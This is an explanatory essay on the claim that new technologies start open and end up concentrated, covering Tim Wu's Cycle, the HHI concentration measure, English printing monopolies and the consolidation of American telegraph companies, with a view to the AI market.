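# From open access to concentrated control: what past technologies imply for the AI market

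## The claim that new technologies start open and end closed

Many writers on technology hold that new ways of communicating start out open to amateurs and small firms and end up controlled by a few large companies. They tell this story about the telephone, radio, film and the internet, and now about artificial intelligence. The best-known version comes from Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who popularized the phrase "net neutrality". In *The Master Switch* (2010), Wu traced American communications industries over about 150 years and found a recurring pattern, which he called "the Cycle".

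### Wu's Cycle

Each turn of the Cycle begins with inventors and hobbyists. Their equipment is crude and few of them make money, but they expect the new technology to remake society. As more people adopt it, customers tire of poor quality and unreliable service, and older firms start to fear for their income. A mogul then brings order, often with help from the federal government. One company or a cartel decides who may use the technology and how, until a new invention upsets the arrangement and reopens the industry. In a passage reproduced in BoffoSocko's *Quote from The Master Switch by Tim Wu*, Wu summarizes the closing as a movement "from somebody's hobby to somebody's industry". He adds that an industry closed for too long is "ripe for ingenuity's assault".

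Wu's claim draws much of its force from his acknowledgement that closed systems can benefit customers. *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, a law journal review of his book by Peter Decherney, Nathan Ensmenger and Christopher Yoo (2011), gathers the passages in which he admits the drawbacks of openness. It quotes him as writing that the mogul's arrival heralds "a golden age" and that "a hunger for quality and scale" drives the closing. He credits the closed radio networks with building a large audience for good programmes, and he praises Apple's locked-down phones and tablets for working so smoothly. On this account, most customers want the closed product and the mogul is happy to sell it to them, so an industry can close without anyone behaving especially badly.

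Wu is less consistent about whether the Cycle has to happen. In places he describes it as almost inevitable. Elsewhere he concedes that television skipped the open phase, that AOL's merger with Time Warner failed as a bid for control, and that Ted Turner, as much a mogul as anyone in the book, opened up cable television. In *The end of Internet history?*, his reply to a hostile review, Wu (2010) treated the internet's future as an open question.

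The wavering over whether closing is certain matters because Wu wants to prevent the next one. His remedy, the "Separations Principle", would keep apart the companies that create information, the ones that run the networks, and the ones that supply devices and other points of access. Such a rule would be pointless if closing were certain. Otherwise, a lawmaker needs to know when closing happens and which firms the rule covers. Mueller (2011), reviewing *The Master Switch*, could not decide whether Google, the obvious company to apply the rule to, was a creator or a disseminator of information.

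### From common land to knowledge

Writers who tell a similar story about knowledge often call it enclosure. Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, in several waves, English landowners turned common land into private property with the help of the state. They did not always put up fences. Boyle (2008) explains in *The Second Enclosure Movement* that ownership usually changed, leaving a single landholder with land that many people had used.

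James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, made the comparison with ideas famous, though *Fencing off ideas* (Boyle, 2002) names Yochai Benkler, Pamela Samuelson and David Lange among others who had used the same image. He argues that lawmakers and courts are enclosing a "commons of the mind". Patents have spread to gene sequences and business methods, copyright terms have grown longer, and a European directive has created property rights in databases, so material that people once treated as free to build on now has an owner.

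The comparison with the English enclosures also raises a question about output. Many economic historians defend the enclosures by arguing that a single owner would pay for drainage and rotate crops, which commoners had little reason to do, so the land fed more people. More recent scholars doubt that production rose as much as the defenders think. Whoever is right, people can lose access to a resource while its output grows, so an account that considers only access or only output will mislead.

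The other is a difference Boyle himself insists on. Land is rival, meaning that one use can prevent another: a field under the plough can't be grazed. Any number of people can read the same text or study the same gene sequence at once, so overuse is no reason to fence it. AI involves both kinds of resource. A trained model's parameters can be copied as easily as a text, but the chips and electricity needed to train and run it are rival. Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, emphasises the physical side, comparing the industry's data centres, cooling systems and power supply to heavy industry more than to software.

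### The claim applied to AI

Wu has since extended his argument to AI. In the introduction to *The Age of Extraction* (2025), he asks what became of the broad prosperity and democracy that people expected from the internet in the 1990s. He answers that a handful of platforms took most of the new money, and that the form of economic power to watch now is the "artificially intelligent tech platform". His account of how closed industries reopen has changed since 2010. In *The Master Switch*, they reopened mostly through invention. In *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'* (2025), an interview with Josie Cox for Columbia's alumni magazine, he described a different "recurring cycle", in which the public pushes back against concentrated wealth, and gave political examples such as the Progressive Era and the New Deal.

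Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the internet's open standards let large technology companies grow, and that those companies then built a "closed superstructure" on top. It says the same companies now want to become "Big AI" by the same exclusionary means. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (November 2026) proposed that the AI market could become concentrated even without a boom, because a crash could let the dominant firms absorb their failing rivals, as happened with the railroads.

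Andy Konwinski's Laude Institute brings AI researchers together to discuss open research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) writes that frontier work has outgrown what any single university can support, and he calls for a shared research commons with enough computing power for that work. He doesn't believe that technologies go from open to closed automatically. According to *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026), he told a meeting in San Francisco that the frontier "closes through a series of decisions" by the people in the room.

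These writers all say that AI is closing or may close, but they mean different things by it. Wu is concerned with what platforms can take from the businesses and customers who depend on them, Brookings with gatekeepers, Wheeler with mergers, and Konwinski with whether an academic can do frontier research without joining a private company. Some of these concerns could prove correct even if others do not.

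### Access, concentration and control

The claim conflates three things that can change independently. Access is whether a newcomer can legally and affordably use a technology, build on it or enter its market. Concentration is how much of a market its largest firms hold. Control over content or use is the power to decide what people say through a technology or do with it.

The early United States Post Office had a monopoly, yet Congress had it carry newspapers of every viewpoint at subsidised rates, which resulted in wide access and very little control over content. Paul Starr, in *The American Prospect* (2011), cites this as evidence against Wu's belief that the structure of an industry decides how freely people can speak through it. Before 2007, by contrast, several carriers sold mobile phones and anybody could buy one, but the carriers blocked customers from installing software of their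 own choice, as Fortune's *The puzzling pessimism of Tim Wu* (2010) recalls. Wu's account of film confuses market concentration with control over content. Starr points out that Wu counts the fall of the studio United Artists in the early 1980s as the industry's second closing, although it brought nothing like the Production Code, the censorship regime of the 1930s.

Timcke argues that in AI, too, a growing number of people can rent machine expertise while ownership of the machinery becomes more concentrated. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) likewise separates the questions of who controls AI, who benefits from it, and who answers for its failures. The word "closure" is useful only if the writer specifies whether it means a lasting loss of access, a lasting rise in concentration, or both.

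Concentration is the easiest of these to put a number on. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with three firms holding 50, 30 and 20 per cent has an HHI of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the two smaller firms merge, each remaining firm holds half the market and the index rises to 5,000. Ten equal firms would score 1,000, and a monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one giant and many small rivals scores higher than one with the same number of equal firms.

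The HHI depends heavily on how one defines the market. When a court-approved settlement broke up AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, in 1984, seven regional companies took over local service. If they had been equal in size, the national HHI for local calls would have been about 1,430. But as Decherney and colleagues note, a customer in Chicago could buy local service from only one of them, and for that customer the index was 10,000. Any figure for "the AI market" will have the same problem, since chips, models and applications are separate layers with different sellers. The index also doesn't measure access, so the Post Office would get the same score as a monopoly that refused half its customers.

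### Different meanings of "open", different causes

Decherney and colleagues make the main objection to the Cycle. They argue that Wu uses "open" in different senses across his episodes, and that the episodes closed for different reasons, so comparing them makes them look more alike than they were. Wu counts three turns of the Cycle in the telephone industry alone, and in their view each relies on a different definition of openness.

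Part of the trouble is that openness can mean different things in what economists call horizontal and vertical relations. Two companies that sell local calls in the same town are horizontal rivals. A company that sells answering machines or long-distance service to people on another company's local network has a vertical relation to the network's owner, because it needs the network and doesn't want to replace it. A horizontal remedy is meant to break up a monopoly, while a vertical remedy leaves the monopoly in place and makes its owner share. In AI, a start-up that trains a model to compete with the leading laboratories and a start-up that builds a legal assistant on a laboratory's model both want openness, but a rule that helped the legal assistant might do nothing for the rival model.

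The reviewers attribute some of the turning points to moguls and others to patents, antitrust cases and intellectual movements. They also doubt that dominance lasts. IBM and AT&T led in the 1980s, AOL, Microsoft and Intel led in the 1990s, and by 2011 Google was already facing challenges from Facebook and Netflix. This argument is much less convincing now that Google and Facebook are standard examples of entrenched platforms.

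Starr reached much the same verdict as Yoo, even though Yoo is a long-standing critic of network neutrality rules and Starr takes Wu's side in those policy fights. This makes it less likely that Yoo simply dislikes where Wu's history leads. Starr complains that Wu never gives a cause that would make industries swing back and forth, and that he treats the Cycle sometimes as an eternal feature of human affairs, sometimes as a product of capitalism, and sometimes as peculiar to information industries. Mueller adds that one could use the book to argue either that the economics of these industries force them to close or that bad policy does. He still grants that information industries that look limitless at first "routinely consolidate", and nothing in the other two reviews refutes that. The objection is strong against the idea of a single law, but it leaves open the more modest claim that closing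 is common.

Long before Wu, economists had proposed causes, mostly for changes in vertical integration, which means one firm owning several stages of production. Decherney and colleagues describe four such theories, which point to different patterns. George Stigler thought that young industries start out integrated because nobody else makes the parts they need, split up once the market is large enough for specialist suppliers, and integrate again in decline. American cable television fits the first two stages: cable operators had ownership ties to 50 per cent of cable networks in 1990 and only 6 per cent in 2009. Clayton Christensen also thought that integrated firms win early, while products are not yet good enough for customers. Once products are better than customers need, speed and customisation matter more and looser structures win, until competition returns to price and favours integration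 again. William Abernathy and James Utterback argued nearly the opposite. Before an industry settles on a "dominant design", uncertainty favours flexible producers. Afterwards, price competition favours heavy investment in specialised production, which many scholars expected to bring integration, though later ones pointed out that long contracts could serve the same purpose. David Teece combined that idea with bargaining power. Once the design is settled, an inventor depends on whoever supplies the other inputs the product needs, and will either sign long contracts with them or buy them. The last two theories predict something like Wu's pattern without relying on a mogul. Tests of them have had mixed results, and Steven Klepper found that car making became more integrated as it matured while six other industries showed no consistent pattern.

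Anyone forecasting AI has to choose among these accounts. If Stigler is right, large integrated firms are normal in a young industry, which may become less integrated as it grows. But today's variety could be an early stage before acquisitions begin, if Teece is right.

### Past cases as a forecast

Using the Cycle to predict AI means taking what forecasters call the outside view. A city estimating how long a new tram line will take to build can study the plans, the soil and the contractor, which is the inside view, or it can first look up how long similar lines (the reference class) took elsewhere. The outside view is often more accurate than careful study of the details, because planners tend to overlook how projects usually go wrong. It works well when there are many past cases, all of them recorded, and they resemble the new one in the respects that matter.

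Wu's cases fall short on each of these counts. They are few and come from one country and mostly from one century. Starr says that the Cycle does not reliably appear in other countries or periods, and that the history of book publishing does not fit it. A writer looking for industries that closed will find them, and few books are written about industries that stayed fragmented. The cases also overlap. American telephony, radio and television shared a regulator and some large companies, so they may not be independent pieces of evidence.

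Because the cause is missing, it is also unclear which cases belong in the class. If capitalism drives the Cycle, electricity and oil belong, and perhaps so does every industry with large factories. If the Cycle is specific to information industries, electricity doesn't belong, and someone has to decide whether AI is an information industry or more like a power company. Any probability for AI has to account for that choice as well as the small number of cases.

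### Testing the claim case by case

One way to limit the damage is to ask the same questions of every technology, including the ones Wu left out.

1. How open was the start? Founding legends are a poor guide. Decherney and colleagues think Wu overstated how open the Apple II computer was, and The Nation (2026) faults *The Age of Extraction* for accepting some of the technology industry's "self-mythology".
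2. What closed: access, ownership, or control over content and use? And at which layer?
3. When did it close, counting from the first commercial use?
4. By which mechanism? The candidates include an exclusive right such as a patent or licence, falling costs that favour the largest producer, a refusal to connect with rival networks, mergers, and a government order.
5. Who did it? It may have been a dominant firm, but it may also have been the state, or smaller competitors who were glad to sell.
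6. Did it last, and if not, what ended it?
7. Did prices fall and use spread in the meantime?

The question about prices and use is about whether a closing did harm. The other six test whether the claim is true. A technology that began under tight control would contradict the first half of the claim. A mature technology whose market newcomers could still enter cheaply would contradict the second half, even if a few firms had grown large. If concentration rose while access stayed wide, the claim would be right about concentration but wrong about access, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about a technology closing.

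If past technologies closed because of unrelated causes, it would still be true that technologies often close, but this would be no reason to expect AI to do the same unless one of those causes is at work in AI too.

The claim also needs a time limit. Without one, a defender can describe any open industry as being at an early stage and any reopened industry as starting a new cycle, so no historical case could contradict the claim.

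## Printing: royal charter, licensing and copyright

In England, the setting of the oldest case, control of printing became concentrated through exclusive legal rights, which governments later also used for radio. The Crown gave a London guild control of the trade, later decrees capped the number of printers, and booksellers then claimed permanent rights to individual books. Each of these restrictions eventually ended. Control on that scale was much harder to impose in the German-speaking lands, where many governments shared power.

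### An open trade with few firms in each town

Johannes Gutenberg and his partners set up the first European business using movable type in Mainz around 1447. They tried but failed to keep the method secret. Printing was much cheaper than copying by hand. In 1483 a press in Italy spent three florins setting every twenty pages of Plato's dialogues and printed almost a thousand copies, when a good scribe could charge one florin for a single copy of twenty pages.

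In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) collected data on output and competition in European printing cities from 1454 to 1600. They identified firms mainly from inscriptions in the books the firms printed. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* (2015) covers more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities.

In law, almost anyone could start. Printing fell outside the guild rules that governed other crafts, and rulers took little interest in it until the Reformation showed them what it could do. The obstacle was money. In the mid-1500s a full set of equipment cost between four and ten years of a skilled worker's wages, and a printer had to pay for paper long before the books sold. In a 2017 draft of their paper, Dittmar and Seabold sorted the printing cities by how many firms were at work:

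| | 1500 | 1525 | 1550 | 1575 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with printing | 83 | 122 | 150 | 188 |
| One firm | 42% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| Two firms | 19% | 16% | 21% | 17% |
| Three or four firms | 14% | 17% | 15% | 19% |
| Five or more firms | 24% | 21% | 20% | 23% |

Printing began with open access and high concentration. On the eve of the Reformation, the median printing town in German-speaking Europe had two firms, which means an HHI of at least 5,000. The town is a reasonable definition of the market because books were heavy and water ruined them, and printers usually reprinted a text locally instead of shipping it even a short distance.

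The table is also evidence against the idea that concentration always rises as an industry ages. The number of printing cities more than doubled in 75 years, but the mix of one-firm and many-firm towns hardly changed. However, firm counts miss collusion, which was common. In 1480 the two largest printers in Venice, Nicolas Jenson and Johannes de Colonia, formed a syndicate with several smaller firms. The two had produced a third of the city's titles in the previous decade. Both men died within a year, and the syndicate dissolved.

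### Printers' deaths as a natural experiment

Dittmar and Seabold used deaths like those two to study the effects of competition. A master printer's death came at a more or less random moment, so it avoided a problem with simply comparing towns with many printers to towns with few, which is that a town with many printers may also have been richer or more open to new ideas. The death weakened his firm, because few heirs had his skills and contacts, and ended his agreements with rivals. New firms then entered the market. Among German-speaking cities, each death of an active printer between 1508 and 1517 was associated with roughly one additional firm.

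In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) examined what those cities printed after Martin Luther circulated his theses in 1517. Most authors' beliefs are unknown, so they trained a statistical model on the book titles of 459 writers whose religion they knew, and it classified 86 per cent of those writers correctly. Cities with one more printing firm just before the Reformation printed about 20 per cent more Protestant content, after allowing for the size and type of their earlier output. The link between competition among printers and later Protestant reforms of city law was strongest in towns under a feudal lord and fairly weak in self-governing ones.

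They attribute this to who paid the printers. A town's only printer usually depended on work from the council, and most councils at first opposed the reformers. In towns with several printers, one normally held the council's contract, and the others had less to lose by printing the reformers' work. Many printers had no strong loyalty to either side. In Erfurt, Johan Knappe published both Luther and the papal bull condemning him.

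The estimates based on printers' deaths confirm that competition increased religious printing, but they give less clear evidence that it favoured Luther's side. In the 2017 draft, one more firm raised the chance that a city would produce at least 25 Protestant titles by 14 percentage points, and at least 25 Catholic titles by 24 points. The Protestant effect was larger only at the threshold of 50 titles, at 18 points against a statistically insignificant 5 for Catholic titles. The safer conclusion is that an extra printer led to more books and more religious argument.

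Books also became cheaper. In a 2019 article for the LSE Business Review, Dittmar and Seabold report that book prices fell by 2.4 per cent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or about nine-tenths over a hundred years. When another firm entered a town, prices there fell by a further 25 per cent. These figures give some idea of what readers stood to lose if a government kept new printers out.

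### The charter of 1557

William Caxton brought the press to England in 1476. London already had a guild for the book trade, the Stationers' Company, dating from 1403, whose early members sold, copied and bound manuscripts. Printing outside London shrank before the guild had any legal monopoly. The book-history blog post *world book heritage 39a press control* (2020) says that provincial presses died out in the 1520s and that the Company used London's economic dominance to ease them out. Parliament was also restricting foreign booksellers, and in 1534 it forbade people to buy books retail from them.

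In 1557 Mary I and her husband Philip granted the Stationers' Company a royal charter that barred anyone in England from printing for sale unless they were a member or held a royal patent. Most of the charter's other terms were normal for a guild, but this one was unusual because London custom generally let a member of one company work in another's trade (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*). The Company had 97 freemen (UWM Libraries Special Collections, *Expiration of the Licensing Act*).

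The Company also required members to obtain a licence from its wardens for each book and enter the title in its register. It gave whoever entered a title the sole right to print it, with no time limit. He could sell that right or leave it in his will, but only under the Company's rules. Authors could not hold the right because they were not members. The charter's restriction on who could print at all and the register's restriction on who could print a given book ended almost eighty years apart.

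Historians disagree about why the Crown granted the charter. Its preamble presents it as a remedy for seditious and heretical books. Harry Ransom and others accepted this explanation and argued that the Stationers received a near-monopoly in return for policing the press. Cyndia Clegg, D. M. Loades and John Feather think it was an ordinary guild charter, which the Stationers had been seeking since at least 1542. Mary had to issue another proclamation against heretical books only a year after granting it. When the Protestant Elizabeth I came to the throne, she confirmed the charter almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which would be odd if its purpose had been to suppress Protestants. Official licensing was also rare. W. W. Greg found about fifty licences from the authorities among the 1,600 titles registered between 1557 and 1571.

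Deazley sides with the sceptics, who have the better evidence that the 1557 charter was not a bargain of monopoly for censorship. The Tudors censored books mainly after publication, through proclamations and treason laws. But by Clegg's own count, the share of registered titles with the Church's approval rose from 3 per cent in the 1560s to 42 per cent in the 1580s. Such a bargain did develop about thirty years after the charter, and the Stationers themselves proposed it.

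### Ten patent holders and twenty master printers

By the 1570s the monopoly was dividing the trade. Elizabeth had granted patents over whole classes of book. According to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008), London had close to 200 printers in 1577, but no more than ten stationers held the most profitable work. One had bibles, another law books, another the alphabet primer and the catechism. Francis Flower, who held the patent for the Latin grammar, was not a printer and leased it out for £100 a year. The other printers complained to the government of ruin and "excessive prices".

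John Wolfe led a group of them who printed the protected books. He went to prison in 1582 for asserting that anyone could print any lawful book, whatever the Queen commanded. The following year he acknowledged his error, and the Company admitted him and gave him a share in the patent on the primer and catechism. Others kept printing protected books. Flower sued one of them, Robert Bourne, in 1586, and Bourne answered that the patents left ordinary printers with little except ballads and "toyes".

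In May 1586 the leading Stationers defended the patents in a petition to the Privy Council, the monarch's advisers. They argued that the first printer pays the author while later printers copy the book without paying for it, so without protection nobody would be the first to print a book. This is still the standard economic argument for copyright. They also argued that heresy and treason would spread if anybody could print, whereas the government could watch a few known men.

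A month later the Star Chamber, a royal court, gave them most of what they wanted. It banned new presses outside London, except at Oxford and Cambridge. Anyone who had set up a press in the previous six months had to leave it idle until the "excessiue multitude" of printers had shrunk to a number that the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought suitable. The Company's wardens could seize illegal presses and have them broken up.

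The court tightened the rules again in 1637. It capped the number of master printers at twenty, according to History of Information, and limited the presses and apprentices each could have. This cap is probably not directly comparable with the figure of 200 printers in 1577, which probably includes men who worked for the master printers as well as the masters themselves, who owned the printing houses. Registration became compulsory, and anyone who ran an unauthorised press faced the pillory and a whipping through the City.

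Many books escaped these rules. Greg estimated that between 1576 and 1640 printers registered only 60 to 70 per cent of the books that London produced. Foreign presses were a bigger problem. Imports rose when war broke out in central Europe and English readers wanted news of it. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008) gives Clegg's figures for the increase. Continental imprints averaged 31 a year in the five years before 1621 and reached 59 in 1621. The number of books printed in the Netherlands doubled between 1618 and 1620 and tripled in 1622 and 1623. That is why so much of the 1637 decree concerns ports. It banned all imports of books in English and allowed other foreign books to land only in London, where a bishop or archbishop and the Company's officers had to be present when merchants opened the packs.

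### Why Parliament let the monopoly lapse

The 1637 decree lasted until 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber. Parliament soon issued press controls of its own. After the monarchy returned, the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* restored most of the old system. It barred new master printers until their number had fallen to twenty, and allowed only four makers of type. The Act was in force from 1662 to 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695.

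The government no longer trusted the Stationers' Company to enforce licensing. The Company's members profited from selling books, so they were half-hearted censors. Sir Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, considered them among the chief culprits.

Hostility to the monopoly did more to end the system than any belief in a free press. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) traces much of the argument to the philosopher John Locke, who advised his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament. Locke attacked the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers" for its monopoly on the Latin classics, which it printed badly and sold at "excessive rates". He thought a publisher's right might reasonably last 50 or 70 years, but found it absurd for anyone to own the works of writers who had died before printing existed. In April 1695 Clarke took the Commons' reasons for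 refusing to renew the Act to the House of Lords. The Commons argued that the Act had not achieved its purpose, that the ordinary law could deal with treasonable books, and that the Company was abusing its position and restraining trade. The Lords gave way, and both the licensing of books before publication and the cap on the number of printers ended that May.

Printers soon set up in towns such as Birmingham, Chester and Salisbury. Outside London there was only one regular newspaper in 1702, but there were at least forty by 1750. Most books still came from London, which had the capital and the trade connections. Newcomers went into newspapers because they were cheaper to produce. Removing the legal barrier restored access at once, but it did little to reduce concentration in book publishing, where newcomers needed more money.

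### The claim to own a book for ever

In 1695, the owners of valuable titles worried most about losing legal backing for their register. They lobbied Parliament for a replacement, and in 1710 it passed the Statute of Anne, the first English copyright act. The act protected a registered book for fourteen years, and for fourteen more if the author was still alive when that term ended, according to the Stationers' Company's *History*. Authors could now hold the right, although in practice publishers usually bought it from them, as Rogers (2023) notes in *The Stationers' Company*.

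As the first copyrights expired, the leading London booksellers argued that the statute had only added penalties to an older right. They said that under the common law an author, or whoever had bought the work from him, owned it for ever. In 1769 the Court of King's Bench agreed, in a case about *The Seasons* by the poet James Thomson, who had died in 1748. The Lord Chancellor then permanently banned the defendant's edition. For a few years, the English courts upheld perpetual monopolies on individual books, although Parliament had apparently limited them to 28 years.

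The challenge came from Scotland, which had kept its own courts and legal tradition after its union with England. Alexander Donaldson, a Scottish bookseller, reprinted English books once the statutory term had expired. In 1773 the Scottish Court of Session rejected perpetual copyright in a case against him. In England, Thomas Becket had already won an injunction to stop Donaldson from printing *The Seasons*, and he appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court.

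Most of the judges whom the Lords consulted in 1774 sided with the booksellers. *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)* (Deazley, 2008) shows that observers misrecorded one judge's opinion, so a six-to-five majority for perpetual copyright was recorded as a majority against it. The Lords overruled the judges. Lord Camden warned that the booksellers would charge whatever "their avarice chuses to demand", and *Choking the Channel of Public Information* (Carter, 2015) recounts how Lord Effingham tied the case to the liberty of the press. Lawyers still argue over whether the Lords thought that the statute had replaced a common-law right or that no such right had ever existed. Either way, a rival printer could print a book once its statutory term was over.

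The London booksellers immediately returned to Parliament to seek a bill giving them fourteen more years of copyright. Booksellers in Edinburgh, Glasgow and York petitioned against it, as did some in London who did not own the old titles. The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords did not. Some exclusive rights survived. Oxford and Cambridge obtained perpetual copyright in books that authors had given them, on the ground that the money would support education. The Stationers' joint business in almanacs, which for generations had sold up to half a million copies a year, lost its monopoly in the old form but kept some control of the market.

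It is harder to establish how much readers gained. The printers of 1577, Locke and Camden all complained about prices, but each was arguing a case, and their complaints do not show how far prices fell after 1695 or 1774. Dittmar and Seabold measured a 25 per cent fall in prices when another firm entered a town, though in a different century and in mostly unregulated markets. Their finding makes it likely that prices fell after 1774, but does not show by how much.

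### Where governments competed

England's rulers could confine printing to a few places because one government ruled the whole country and most of the trade worked in its capital. In the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of the German-speaking lands, free cities set much of their own policy, and princes and bishops governed the other territories. A city council could silence its own printers but not those of the next town. Printers could also move, and in the data for all of Europe, 8 per cent of them moved permanently from one city to another.

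Because power was divided among many rulers, no one could close the whole printing trade, but individual towns could still restrict it. City authorities in Zürich arrested printers who broke the Lenten fast in protest, and several German towns restricted religious printing once the Reformation had begun. Since books were expensive to transport, a council with one obedient printer could keep many of them out, and readers in a badly governed town might have benefited little from the division of power.

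England faced the same limit with books printed abroad. The Crown had no power over Dutch presses, so it watched the harbours, but in the 1620s the books still came in. Scotland was a more serious problem for the booksellers, because Donaldson could sell in the same kingdom and a Scottish court agreed with him. John Wolfe had made much the same argument two centuries earlier, under the government that had granted the patents. He was imprisoned, but he received a share in one of the patents when the dispute ended.

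## Telegraph and telephone: how competing networks became one

Telegraph companies had a reason to merge that printers never had, because they depended on one another to deliver messages, while a printer could sell a book alone. A company whose wires stopped at Buffalo could not get a message to Chicago unless another company carried it the rest of the way. Within fifteen years, a near-monopoly replaced 75 American telegraph companies. The telephone industry consolidated more slowly and with more help from the federal government. Both technologies began under a patent, so neither was open to everyone at the start.

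### Seventy-five companies

In 1843 Congress gave Samuel Morse $30,000 to build an experimental line between Washington and Baltimore, and the following May he sent a message over it. Morse, who knew he was no businessman, offered his patent to the federal government for $100,000, but it declined. Some politicians wanted to accept. Henry Clay, who was running for president in 1844, wrote that private owners could "monopolize intelligence", meaning news, and the Postmaster General called for public ownership in both 1845 and 1846 (Janson and Yoo, 2013, *The Wires Go to War*).

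Tomas Nonnenmacher, an economic historian, explains how the telegraph industry came to have so many owners. Amos Kendall, Morse's business manager, failed to raise money for a single national system, so he sold the patent right piecemeal to regional investors. They built the lines most likely to be profitable, from New York to Boston, Buffalo, Washington and New Orleans. One of Morse's partners insisted on managing his own share of the patent. Two other inventors, Royal House and Alexander Bain, had their own telegraphs, and companies using their patents built lines on the same routes.

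By 1851 the Census Bureau counted 75 companies with 21,147 miles of wire. Ten of them ran lines into New York City. Four competed for messages between New York and Buffalo, and rates on that route fell by more than half as new companies arrived. Nobody had planned this competition. Morse and Kendall had both tried to find a single owner with enough money, who could have used Morse's patent to keep many of these companies out.

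### Lines that met and lines that competed

The companies on the Buffalo route competed for customers, but each also needed partners beyond its own line, because many telegrams started or finished on another company's wires. A telegram from Boston to St Louis could pass through five companies. Any of them might garble or lose it, and none took responsibility when that happened. Each therefore had reason to spend less on good wire and careful operators than a single owner of the whole route would have. Most telegrams concerned business, and a wrong price could do more damage than a lost message.

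*Law, emerging technology and market structure* (Nonnenmacher, 1996) considers three remedies. Courts could have held every company to the same standard, companies and customers could have written contracts that promised quality, or one firm could have owned the whole route. The courts had little success enforcing the states' telegraph laws, and the industry ended up with a single owner.

Western Union, which eventually bought the rest, gave much the same explanation. In 1868 Congressman E. B. Washburne of Illinois proposed a government telegraph, and the company replied the next year with a pamphlet, *The Proposed Union of the Telegraph and Postal Systems*. It argued that when many small companies each set their own charges, a customer sending a long-distance telegram had to pay the sum of those charges, and nobody could promise accuracy, speed or a low uniform price. The pamphlet quoted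 Frank Scudamore, the official whose reports persuaded Britain to nationalise its telegraphs, because he had argued for a single management on the same grounds, although he wanted a public monopoly and Western Union a private one.

This argument justifies merging lines that meet end to end, but it is much weaker for lines that run side by side. The telegraph companies merged both kinds. Between 1846 and 1852 the main lines bought most of the smaller lines that fed them. Competitors then began to combine. By 1857 most of the remaining companies were regional monopolies, and the six largest had signed the "Treaty of Six Nations", a pooling agreement to share business instead of competing for it. By 1864 only two of the six were left, Western Union and the American Telegraph Company. A newcomer, the United States Telegraph Company, had built a rival network from smaller firms and was competing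 with both. Western Union absorbed the other two companies in 1866 and then had over 90 per cent of the market, which means an HHI above 8,100.

Mergers between competitors saved some money, because one company could string all the wires between two cities on the same poles and keep one office in each town where there had been several. But they also ended the competition that had cut the Buffalo rates in half. Mergers of connecting lines made entry harder, since a newcomer could no longer start with a single good route and now needed a network large enough to compete with Western Union's. In his thesis, Nonnenmacher found that the telegraph companies also signed exclusive contracts with railroads and with the press, bought up patents, and refused to connect rivals to their systems. The exclusive contracts are the best evidence that the companies also wanted market power, since such contracts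 do nothing to make a telegram more accurate.

### Falling prices and high profits

Western Union's average charge fell from $1.09 a message in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, while its traffic grew from 5.8 million messages to 63.2 million. Over the same period, 30 to 40 percent of its revenue was net profit. At the 1900 price, a typical telegram therefore cost the company about 18 to 21 cents to send. Some of the margin had to repay the investors who had financed the lines, so not all of it was monopoly profit.

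The fall in prices may have been smaller than these figures suggest. Western Union reported in a pamphlet that it handled 10.1 million messages and took in $5.7 million in the year to June 1867, or 57 cents a message. The average charge fell by about half from that figure, compared with nearly three-quarters from Nonnenmacher's. But the company was fending off a government competitor and had a strong reason to make its prices look low. American prices in general also fell over those decades, from a level that the Civil War had inflated.

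Even so, telegrams became much cheaper under the monopoly. Competition had cut rates faster in the early years, although some of the companies that cut them went bankrupt. After 1866, new companies could no longer enter the industry easily, but customers had more access because far more of them could afford to send a telegram.

### The Telegraph Act of 1866

Congress reacted in the same year. Its members suggested encouraging competitors, regulating charges and buying Western Union's lines. Senator B. Gratz Brown called such measures an "entering wedge" against the monopoly, a phrase Wolff takes as his theme in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*. The milder law that passed let telegraph companies build across public land, along post roads and over navigable waters, which helped newcomers as much as Western Union. In *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Pennsylvania Railroad Company* (1904), the U.S.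 Supreme Court held that Congress had the power to grant these rights.

In return, the companies had to give government messages priority, at rates that the Postmaster General set each year. The federal government could also buy their lines at a price fixed by outside appraisers. The Act, as the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted it, allows a purchase "at any time after the expiration of five years", although Janson and Yoo describe the option as expiring after five years. The government never used the option.

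Reformers introduced more than seventy bills for a government telegraph between 1866 and 1890, and congressional committees reported favourably on the idea sixteen times, but Western Union's lobbyists defeated nearly all the legislation that threatened the company. Wolff sees the 1866 Act as more than a failure, because by accepting its terms Western Union admitted that the federal government had a legitimate interest in how the company ran the telegraph.

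### Britain and the Continent

Most European governments ran the telegraph as a public service from early on. Britain left it to private companies until 1870, when it nationalised them. The United States and Britain, the two countries that had relied on private companies, therefore each came to have a single national network within four years of each other, although the state owned Britain's.

Western Union used statistics for 1866 to argue that government ownership served people badly. The United States had a telegraph office for every 7,549 people, while continental Europe had one for every 60,249. But the company's own table weakens this argument. Switzerland and Belgium, which had government telegraphs, had one office for about every 10,000 people and every 12,416 people respectively. Both had more offices per person than Britain, where private companies still ran the telegraph and there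 was one office for every 13,750. Russia, with one for every 221,508, pulled the European average down. A state monopoly could therefore give people wide access or very little.

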